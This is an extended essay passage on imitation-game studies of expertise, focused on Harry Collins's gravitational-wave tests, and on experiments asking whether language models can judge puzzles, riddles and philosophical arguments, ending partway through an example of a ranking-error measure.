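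These results fit the idea that people learn to talk about a way of life by listening to those who live it. The colour-blind pretenders had never seen what they were describing, but this hardly affected their performance. However, the two conditions had different judges as well as different pretenders. Perhaps blind people are better judges because they have had more reason to think about how their lives differ from other people's.

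*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by having every kind of judge assess every kind of pretender. Eight blind people and eight sighted people imagined crossing a road at traffic lights and described what they would do, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read all 32 descriptions, one at a time, and said whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and 39 mobility specialists, sighted professionals who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people.

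The measure here is sensitivity, or d′, from the theory of signal detection:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts as genuine, F is the share of fakes that the judge accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. A judge with no leaning towards either answer and a d′ of 0.94 would be right about 68 per cent of the time.

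| Judges | Sighted people pretending to be blind | Blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Only the 0.24 result is indistinguishable from guessing. Blind and sighted judges were each better at catching people who pretended to belong to their own group, so the blind judges were not better all round.

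But the sighted judges also caught blind pretenders more often than chance, an effect the original experiment had hardly found. An unbiased judge with their score would be right about 63 per cent of the time. They did this without being able to ask questions, so a lifetime of listening apparently doesn't remove every sign of not having seen. The task may have been unusually hard for the pretenders, because sighted people rely on their eyes for almost everything when crossing a road. Still, the result suggests that "indistinguishable" is too strong.

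The column on sighted pretenders has a complication of its own. Genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the fakes only 184, so a judge could have done well simply by trusting the longer ones. (The extra length was partly knowledge, though. Someone crossing with a guide dog has to think about the shape of the kerb, where the button might be and which lane of traffic will shield them from turning cars.)

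The mobility specialists are the most interesting of the three groups for the question of judgement. They can see, so what they know about being blind comes from working with blind people, for 13 years on average. Their score on sighted pretenders fell between those of the blind judges and the other sighted judges, as the theory suggests. But the difference between the specialists and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant, so this is at best a hint that people can learn to judge a way of life from the outside.

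### Nine physicists and a sociologist

Collins took his own test in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven questions to Collins and another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. According to *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016), seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two said Collins was the real physicist. Nobody correctly identified him, so the identification ratio is (0 − 2) / 9, or about −0.22.

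Most of the judges made no identification. The specialists looked for a difference and could not find one, which is impressive, but some accounts have exaggerated the result. *Nature* reported it under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and *faking versus making*, a blog post, wrongly reports that all but one of the judges made an identification. Collins also objects to the suggestion of a hoax, since he was trying to show that he understood the physics.

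At least some of the questions required more than vocabulary. One was whether a laser interferometer could measure the gravitational waves of an imaginary theory, in which a wave makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. An interferometer like LIGO normally compares the lengths of its two arms. A wave of this kind arriving from directly overhead would change both arms equally, so the comparison would show no difference. One respondent proposed adding the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. The other said the answer depended on the wave's direction, and worked out which directions would give no signal and which would give the strongest. Whichever answer was Collins's, he had reasoned about a case that everyday conversation in the field was unlikely to have covered.

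The organisers excluded much that might have exposed the sociologist. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The editing and the lack of personal questions seem fair, because they concern his biography and not his understanding, but the ban on mathematics is harder to defend. *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, points out that a single mathematical problem would have distinguished the physicist from the sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

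So Collins passed a test of the physics that people can do in words. Committees do much of their work that way, but a referee who can't check a derivation has to take it on trust. The reviewer thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who had passed the imitation game would.

The team designed versions of this experiment in which either Evans or a scientist from another field took Collins's place, and they expected the judges to catch the substitute. They did this instead of a true reversal, in which physicists would have pretended to be sociologists.

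### Marking the physicists' answers

By 2015 Collins had been going to about one meeting a year and thought his expertise was fading, so he asked for another test to see how much he had lost. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions. One was how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change if its laser were ten times as powerful. Another was whether anyone can work out how far away a source is when a single detector picks up a continuous signal from it.

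Nine people answered the questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work and had come across such tests before. Their 72 answers went into one shuffled list. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"), so a marker could give each person at most 32 points. The markers were four other gravitational-wave physicists, two informed social scientists, two social scientists without that background, and Collins himself.

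| Who answered | Marks from physicists in the field | Marks from informed social scientists | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists in the field gave Collins 25, close to the 27 they gave their own colleagues. The astronomers and astrophysicists got only 19, or about 2.4 points an answer, not far above "unconvincing". The best of them told Collins that their answers relied on seminars, papers read for review committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. Physicists who worked down the corridor from the specialists, and sat on committees that reviewed such work, barely outscored the social scientists.

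Collins's marking bears more directly on judgement. The totals are misleading because some markers are harsher than others, but we can measure how far each marker separated the specialists from everyone else by subtracting the average of their marks for the other physicists and the social scientists from their mark for the gravitational-wave physicists. This measure excludes Collins's own answers.

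- Physicists in the field: 27 − (19 + 17)/2 = 9
- Collins: 23 − (13 + 11)/2 = 11
- Informed social scientists: 27 − (23 + 20)/2 = 5.5
- Other social scientists: 19 − (17 + 19)/2 = 1

The ordinary social scientists could hardly tell the groups apart. Collins separated them as clearly as the specialists did. The gap between his marks for the groups was slightly larger than theirs, but this does not make him the better judge, because he used more of the scale, marking the weak answers very low.

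Two physicists, one working on theoretical optics and the other on particle physics, later marked the same answers. Gravitational waves were not a central concern at their university. In the order of the table's rows, one gave 25, 18, 18 and 19, a gap of 7, and the other gave 19, 18, 19 and 17, a gap of 0.5. The one with the gap of 7 did better than the informed social scientists, while the other did about as well as someone guessing. These results only partly support the *Physics World* reviewer, who expected general training in physics to count for more than Collins's kind of knowledge. That training gave one of the two physicists almost no help in recognising which answers came from people who knew the field.

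The first of these physicists was also the only marker who scored Collins well below the specialists, with 19 against 25. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that style played a part. If so, surface cues may have helped other markers too. The informed social scientists managed a gap of 5.5, probably not through knowledge of the physics alone. Perhaps specialists write with a precision or confidence that an attentive outsider can notice, and some of Collins's 11 points could have the same source.

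One of Collins's mistakes suggests he was relying on more than style. The second question asked which sources of noise the Einstein Telescope, a planned detector, would avoid by being underground and very cold. Collins thought he had this right and the physicists had it wrong. He believed that gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors, came mainly from wind altering the density of the air, so a shallow tunnel would be enough. After many enquiries he found this had been the accepted view about ten years earlier. Physicists had since worked out that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which require a much deeper tunnel.

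Collins marked the specialists down on this question because he compared their answer with what he believed about mirrors, air and rock, and one of his beliefs was out of date. He was judging the content, though wrongly. A marker who went by tone and polish would have given them full credit, since they presumably sounded as expert on this question as on the others. Collins traced his low marks for two of the physicists' answers to gaps of this kind in his knowledge, and a third to carelessness. Without the gaps, he reckons, he would have given the physicists 25 instead of 23. He had also lost some of his sense of whom in the field to take seriously, which technical questions would not reveal.

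Collins marked himself generously, giving his own answers 28, three points more than the specialists gave them and five more than he gave the specialists. He did the marking four months after writing his answers and recognised only two of them, but as he says, people are bound to agree with their own answers. His marks would have ranked him first of the nine respondents.

### How much can one sociologist prove?

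Nine people wrote the answers, but the most important column of the table contains the marks given by one man, Collins. A single case is weak evidence about how often people acquire such an ability, but it is better evidence against the transmission version of the claim, because Collins had never done the work himself and his marks broadly agreed with those of people who had.

It is less clear how closely Collins and the physicists agreed. Group averages can hide disagreement, because two markers could give the specialists the same total while differing on most of the individual answers. Comparing Collins with each physicist answer by answer would be more informative, especially if it also showed how much the physicists disagreed with one another.

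The task was also easier than refereeing. The questions were in the style of an oral exam, and most of them presumably have answers that the field accepts, whereas a referee has to assess a claim that nobody has made before. The markers did not have to do calculations or say what was wrong with a bad answer. The test shows that Collins could tell people who knew the physics from people who did not. It does not show whether he could have told a good paper by one specialist from a flawed paper by another, which is closer to what people want from a judge.

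Someone can also pass as an expert without being able to judge like one. A respondent can stick to the usual answers, but a marker has to assess whatever comes in, which may include a correct answer in an unfamiliar form or a wrong one that sounds right. Collins argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as producing it. If anything, this understates the value of marking, because marking exposed an error in his understanding of gravity gradients that his own answers had not made obvious to him.

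Most other imitation games show even less about individuals. Collins and Evans stress that their results are mostly statistical and compare the success of whole groups. Even these group results may be unstable. The team won a European grant of about €2.3 million to run the games across several countries from 2011. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), an early aim was to find out how large a sample they needed to get ratios that changed little when the experiment was repeated.

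### Machines as pretenders

Researchers have since run imitation games with language models as the pretenders. The model answers questions but never marks anyone else's answers, so these games are evidence about fluency more than about judgement.

In an early and much-discussed experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 people took part. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

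The experts scored 0.51, far above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five answers. To compare this with the ratios from the earlier games, it can be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1, which gives (0.51 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.39. Colour-blind judges did about as well at catching people who pretended to be colour-blind. The experts could tell the difference, though *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that they did so less reliably than anticipated.

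The model was imitating one man, so readers who knew Dennett's views could use them as a guide. An answer could sound exactly like him and still contain a bad argument, or be good philosophy that he would never have written. Unlike Barish when he argued with Collins, the experts also couldn't follow up a suspicious answer. The experiment shows that a rather primitive model could imitate Dennett's philosophy well enough to mislead specialists about half the time, but it gives no reason to think the model could have identified the best-argued answer of the five.

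*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a closer successor to the Cardiff games. Rock climbers could ask anything of a fellow climber and of ChatGPT-4 posing as one. The model passed in several areas of conversation. It got the facts and the slang right, but it was unconvincing about bodily experience, such as being afraid on a climb or keeping up the discipline of training. This was a pilot study, and the model is now old.

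Blind people had passed as sighted without having seen anything, so it is possible to pass without first-hand experience. Collins would presumably say that the model had never spent time among climbers, who often talk about fear, while Dreyfus would have said that it had no body to be afraid with. Since the model lacked both, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also isn't obvious that a judge of climbing advice needs to have been frightened, though someone who has been may be quicker to notice advice that no frightened person could follow.

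Specialist judges don't always rely on their speciality, either. Segersven and Mannila give an example with professional programmers in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*. The judge asked what the respondents did when they got stuck. One listed sensible steps, from reading the error messages to asking colleagues. The other said it depended on the problem. The judge correctly chose the second as human, partly because real problems vary and partly because the many commas in the first answer looked AI-generated. The first reason draws on experience of programming, while the second is a surface cue that a different prompt might have removed.

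Ordinary judges who relied on such cues did badly in Segersven and Henttonen's own experiment, which consisted of 36 games in Finnish. In each game, a judge had to tell another Finnish speaker from ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03 (right minus wrong, divided by the total).

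The researchers sorted the reasons judges gave after each question. When judges went by language, such as taking slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human being, they were wrong much more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or probed for known weaknesses of language models (0.29, though there were few cases). Yet judges who had looked for signs of a personal life at some point were less confident in their final verdicts. A ratio near zero here is partly due to the machine's skill at pretending and partly to the judges' misplaced trust in slang. If people can be this wrong about what marks a human writer, their impression that a machine sounds like an expert is weak evidence that it is one.

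In the published experiments above, no machine played a comparable game about gravitational-wave physics, but Collins has put some of the field's questions to models. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models the question about the breathing wave and found the answers bland. Most of the models described how detectors like LIGO work, and some said that such a wave would be undetectable. Others made suggestions that overlooked basic facts about the instruments, such as that nobody can turn a detector with arms kilometres long.

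An ordinary version of ChatGPT 5.1 did much better on six simpler questions, such as whether gravitational waves exist and whether LIGO has detected them. Two experts scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, with an average of about 8. One would expect roughly this contrast from a learner that has read widely about a field but never had to reason with its instruments in mind. But the breathing-wave result rests on one question, and as far as the paper lets us guess, the models that failed it date from around the end of 2025 at the latest. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a stronger model would do with the same seven questions and nine physicists.

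## What do specialists know that a paper's text does not show?

In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had founded the search for gravitational waves, published a paper with B. Radak. They reported that pulses in Weber's detectors, large metal bars, coincided with gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from space. If they were right, they deserved a Nobel Prize. Collins asked physicists in the field what they thought of the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it.

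Almost all the specialists had stopped believing in Weber's detections by about 1975, so they saw no reason to look at more of them. Collins and Martin Weinel use the term "domain-specific discrimination" for this non-technical knowledge of whom and what in a field to take seriously. It fades quickly. When the first confirmed gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, Collins saved 104 of the physicists' emails from two early days of discussion. He roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders; a few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told one physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist agreed but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it.

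Someone who has only the papers can badly misjudge how much scientists disagree. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, urged members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about AZT, a drug that makes mothers less likely to pass HIV to their babies. They would have found an apparent controversy about its safety. But Collins explains in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that mainstream scientists hardly disagreed by then about short courses for pregnant women. The critics were still publishing, mostly in places that specialists ignored.

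### Could software have spotted Weber's paper?

Physicists post most of their new papers on arXiv, a server that uses software to flag submissions for a person to check. The software compares a paper's vocabulary with that of existing research communities, then examines how the author uses the most common words, since habits of style also distinguish members of a field. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, ran Weber's paper through the software in 2015 and reported that it did not flag the paper (*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, 2017).

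In the year to July 2015, arXiv rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and its software had flagged 88 per cent of the rejected papers it could process. This figure probably overstates the share of bad papers the software catches, because arXiv generally posts unflagged papers without further review, so the bad papers it misses seldom appear among the rejections. The figure also doesn't measure how many good papers the software flagged.

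Collins and colleagues considered other papers that specialists disregarded, and some of these had defects that a careful reader could have found. One reported gravitational waves from a star that exploded in 1987. By the paper's own account, the waves would have needed as much energy as 2,400 suns turned entirely into energy, far more than any such star contains. Another was a 1978 article on the pressure of sound waves, which Reyes-Galindo had once cited. A referee told him that it dealt with a "silly polemic" based on a misunderstanding, and pointed him to two papers by Lord Rayleigh from the early 1900s. In principle, Reyes-Galindo could have found the problem by reading Rayleigh, but unlike the referee, he didn't know there was a problem to look for.

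Weber's paper is a better example of a defect that its own text does not show, but its citation record offered a clue. The paper made a claim worthy of a Nobel Prize, yet by 2015 it had eight citations, three of them from Collins's own discussions of it. Citation counts are generally a poor guide to a paper's quality. Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper on vaccination and autism, for example, had more than 2,000. But a reader who compared the size of Weber's claim with how few citations it received might well have become suspicious. Repeating the experiment with a current language model would be difficult, because Collins has since written so much about this paper that the model's training data probably includes statements that physicists ignore it.

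### Why ten physicists read no further

In late 2010 a physicist at an established university, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a paper arguing that LIGO could never work because its light travels through a vacuum. Clapham thought that gravitational waves would have an effect only if the light passed through a suitable material. One specialist said that Clapham clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. Collins sent the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists with a list of questions, and ten replied. None had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two knew the journal. None intended to study the paper further.

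Collins drew up eight reasons for ignoring it, the first from his own knowledge of how science works and the rest from the replies.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | What the reason is about |
|---|---|
| Training directs physicists' attention elsewhere | The field's habits |
| Something is off about the style | The writing |
| Never heard of the journal | The journal |
| Never heard of the author | The author |
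| Never came across this article or a similar one by the author | The author |
| The author has achieved little in science | The author |
| The journal and the paper keep citing the same few people | The journal and the author |
| It is a typical attack on relativity, long past its sell-by date | The history of the idea, and partly the argument |

Only the last reason concerns the argument, but the replies contained more physics than the table suggests. Some respondents said that Clapham ignored experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction, and a couple pointed out that the effect, if it existed, would have shown up in many other experiments. One senior theorist rejected the paper on technical grounds alone, because his own earlier calculations disagreed with it. Collins discounts this reply because the calculations used assumptions that Clapham disputed. Collins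 had also told everyone in his email that he was interested only in what they did with papers like this, not in whether the argument was valid. That probably encouraged them to talk about the author and the journal, although he asked separately about technical flaws.

Collins tried to apply the reasons himself and could use only the last. Not having heard of a journal is informative only if you know which journals you should have heard of. Even the circular citations are hard to turn into a rule because, as one respondent pointed out, Collins cites himself about as often as Clapham does.

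Still, some of the physicists learned what they needed from the internet. They looked Clapham up and found little outside fringe journals, and one skimmed the journal's website and saw the same few authors in most issues. They needed some background to interpret this, since an experienced physicist from another field did a similar search and saw no obvious warning signs. Yet Collins and colleagues report that arXiv's software, which lacked that background, would have flagged Clapham's paper. At least for this paper, comparing words would have led to the same practical decision that ten specialists made, though presumably on a different basis.

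### What models cannot overhear

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) builds a general argument about language models on this survey. New science begins in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. They reject most new ideas, and the rest gradually appear in emails, papers and textbooks. For example, early builders of one kind of laser often put a heavy component on the bench because that was the natural place for it. Their lasers failed because the wire to the component was too long. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its odd habit of hanging the component upside down just above the electrode, and their lasers could work even if they did not know why. The explanation in terms of inductance became widely understood only later.

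On this account, a model that learns from writing can therefore give sound answers once people have settled a question in print, but it has no access to the talk in which they settle it. Collins and Thorne add that when a model gets better at a kind of question, it is often because people have since written down the answer or because its developers have added a correction by hand, so its reasoning need not have improved.

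They make a cautious and a bold version of this claim. In the paper's conclusion, they allow that better design and training can improve models, and say only that some apparent gains come from human writing. But they also say that models "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer", and that models fail when somebody asks a new kind of question that nobody has written about. The cautious version is hard to deny. Collins and Thorne used a puzzle to test a prediction that follows from the bold version.

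### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept, because the first choice was right one time in three, so the car is in the remaining box two times in three.

In 2023 the statistician Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see through the doors. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that they had picked up the discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that someone had corrected them. But Collins then tried his own version, with solid doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly.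 Collins and Thorne write that how it managed this "remains a puzzle". It is a puzzle mainly for their own theory, since presumably nobody had published an answer to that version.

So Collins and Thorne invented another version of the Monty Hall problem. In late April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 answered yes. Seven of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none suggested that a survivor might prefer a goat. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their replies, and the other ten all suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

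The comparison behind this striking contrast was unfair. Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to the people before asking the question, whereas the models got only the question. Someone who has just heard that the answer is "switch", and is then asked again with an apocalypse added, will naturally suppose that the apocalypse matters. The exclusions also favoured the people. One rejected reply was a bare "yes", the answer every model gave, and two others disputed the original solution. With all four rejected replies included, the human score is 10 out of 14, or perhaps 11, since the fourth was an unexplained "no". The 20 models were also not independent of one another, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

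The right answer is also unclear, because the question doesn't specify what the contestant wants. One of the ten people remarked that nothing has changed for someone who still wants the car. For someone who wants a goat, box A has a two-in-three chance of containing one, but the host has just opened box C and shown a goat there. Only one person proposed taking that goat. Two of the ten wrongly put the odds at 50:50. The test therefore measured whether respondents thought to question the prize, which is a real part of good judgement but a small part of judging arguments. A follow-up question about what the contestant might want would have shown whether the models couldn't recognise this issue or had merely treated the question as a maths problem.

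### Did later models do better?

Collins and Thorne expected models to answer the apocalypse question correctly within a year or two of publication, because people would have discussed it by then. Their theory would therefore fit either success or failure on that question later, so only new puzzles can test it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the question with newer models, but several groups have run similar tests with altered versions of other familiar puzzles.

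The results partly support Collins and Thorne. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), inspired by Fraser, tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that they kept to the stock reasoning more often than not. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the tricks from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered riddles, while 100 people got 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. The more closely the models could recite a riddle from memory, the worse they tended to do on its altered version.

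Collins and Thorne call it overshadowing when a model overlooks a change to a problem because so much has been written about the original. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives a variant of Monty Hall in which a small change reverses the answer. The doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a fortune to have it back, and the contestant, who can recognise it, wants that one. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep, and the one he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

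If the contestant's own door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have done so. If it hides the car, he had an even chance. The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

and the contestant should stay put. Several models said "switch".

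These experiments also contain evidence against the bold claim. In the riddle experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent right across both kinds of riddle, while the weakest model got 58.5. Their makers presumably drew on much the same public writing, so the difference must come largely from how they built and trained the models. Avena and colleagues ran eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 20 counterintuitive problems. Seven of the eight did better with it, although what people had written about probability was the same for both runs. The best reached 84 per cent, against an average of 59. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, so their averages probably underestimate what the same models could do.

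Models' improvement over time is also hard to attribute to human writing alone. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on pencil-and-paper grid logic puzzles. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none. The model o3 solved 3 per cent in early 2025, and success rates rose sharply from around November 2025. People are unlikely to have published enough new material about grid puzzles within a year to explain this rise. Training on problems with checkable answers is a likelier explanation, and it is compatible with Collins and Thorne's cautious claim.

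### Choosing what to read

The physicists in Collins's survey were mostly deciding how to use their time. One kept a folder of about 800 papers he would have liked to read. Another admitted he might be missing an unknown Einstein. arXiv's moderators have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016), Ginsparg asked the moderators to keep a paper out of the main sections if a journal's editor would not send it to a referee, since referees' time is scarce. New contributors also need the support of established ones, whom Ginsparg described as "our friends and the friends of our friends".

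Knowing whom to ignore helps specialists ration their attention sensibly, but it is a different skill from assessing an argument they have read. Nobody found a mistake in Weber's 1996 paper, because nobody looked for one. Physicists had examined and refuted his earlier published claims about his detectors when those claims threatened LIGO's funding. Many journals hide authors' names from referees so that reputation will not affect the verdict. Those referees could not do their job if judging a paper required knowing who wrote it.

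A good reply to this, at least for experiments, is that a paper can't show everything its authors did. If someone searches old data for coincidences in a hundred ways and reports the one that worked, the text may look perfect, and readers have to rely on what they know about the person. So Weber's record was evidence about whether his result was true, as well as a reason to save time. Knowing the author matters much less for an argument about free will, because the premises and reasoning are all on the page. Specialists may still know that an argument is old and has a standard answer, but that answer is usually in print.

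Collins and Thorne also concede that the obstacle is not permanent. They can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk as Collins did, though, like him, it would still lack a physicist's general training. Collins had already allowed, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), that models might one day be socialised somewhat as children are. Collins and Thorne worry that models would take in speech from everywhere, without the boundaries that experts keep around their own discussions. That is a reason to choose the conversations carefully, but it also assumes that conversation conveys the judgement in question. The argument therefore implies that current models have learned from the wrong talk, and it does not support the transmission version of the critics' claim.

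### Open problems in mathematics

Two results in 2026 counted against the bold claim. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. By July a counterexample found with the model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

No model could have copied these answers from the written record, because nobody had them. Some of the questions must have been new too, since anyone who works on such a problem meets many smaller questions along the way. This matters because a defender might say that Collins and Thorne were talking about new questions, while the main questions here were thoroughly familiar, with decades of partial results to learn from.

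Collins and Thorne also argue that where computers do contribute new knowledge, the field must be close to "hypernormal", meaning that its experts agree so completely about methods that only time and resources limit progress. Mathematicians do agree about what counts as a proof. But people had spent a great deal of time on Erdős's conjecture since 1946, and it is strange to say that they only needed to do more of the same work. If a field becomes hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, no success could count against the theory. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls a similar move the "mimicry trap": people concede that a machine, an animal or a member of a despised group has performed well, then redescribe the performance as imitation so that it proves nothing.

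The results are also some evidence of judgement. A program that checks each step of a proof can reject a false step, but it doesn't suggest which idea to try next, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Something in these systems must favour promising approaches over hopeless ones, though some of the credit may belong to the people using them.

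People had also decided long before that these problems were worth solving, so a model that solves them has not shown that it could have picked them out, or that it could tell which of this month's new papers specialists will still care about in ten years.

The results are weaker evidence about fields without proofs. In mathematics, a model that follows a bad idea will eventually reach a step it can't justify, and the checker can flag that step, both in training and while the model works. Someone interpreting noisy data from a detector, or arguing about free will, has no such check. Weber, an accomplished physicist, was still publishing his detections about twenty years after almost everyone else had stopped believing in them.

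## Do models agree with experts about which arguments are good?

No program can check an argument about free will, so the nearest substitute is to have careful people grade many such arguments and see whether a model gives similar grades. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, which they now call Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). The September 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions, which are texts that assert or argue for something. The topics include ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind, the risks of AI, and decision theory (the study of rational choice).

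Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had models write many, scored them with their best judge models, and picked from those that the judges scored differently. They also kept some bad critiques that the judges had scored highly. This probably makes the dataset harder for models than an ordinary sample of arguments.

The project depends on the premise that people can assess arguments more reliably than conclusions. As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that few of the big debates in philosophy have been settled, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important. They also note that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is weak support, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it works. The better evidence is how closely the raters agreed when they assessed arguments.

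Each critique gets seven marks between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much does the position depend on the claims under attack? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what it says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? |
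| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The rating guide defines centrality and strength in terms of probabilities. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. Showing that X is false would cut this to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, is the share of confidence in Z that a reader should lose. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something minor, so the researchers use only the product to score models.

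Appeals to authority don't count toward an argument's strength score. A critic of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism. The physicists who ignored Weber's last paper relied on knowing whom to take seriously, but that knowledge would help little here.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of facts about how things are can establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset offers a purported counterexample. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem to state plain facts about how things are.

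According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and you can report a belief without sharing it. According to another critique, the second premise implies a moral claim, because if everything she believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

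Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", mentioned a well-known fallacy, and praised the critique as focused and devastating. It also described the premise as "grammatically descriptive", which was nearly the right answer.

Critics of judge models describe this kind of review, which is confident and uses the right vocabulary but reaches the wrong verdict. The error was one of Opus 4's largest on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a typical kind of error because the model reached its conclusion without much thought. Adding a few marked examples to the instructions made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors. A philosophy student might make the same mistake. We need a score for the whole dataset to find out how often models make it.

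### Scoring a ranking

The main measure in 2025 was the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares how a model and an expert rank two critiques of the same position. The error is 0 if the model ranks them in the same order as the expert, the difference between the expert's two marks if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. The researchers average the errors over all the pairs for a position, then over all positions.

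Here are invented overall marks for three critiques of one position.

| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.3 |

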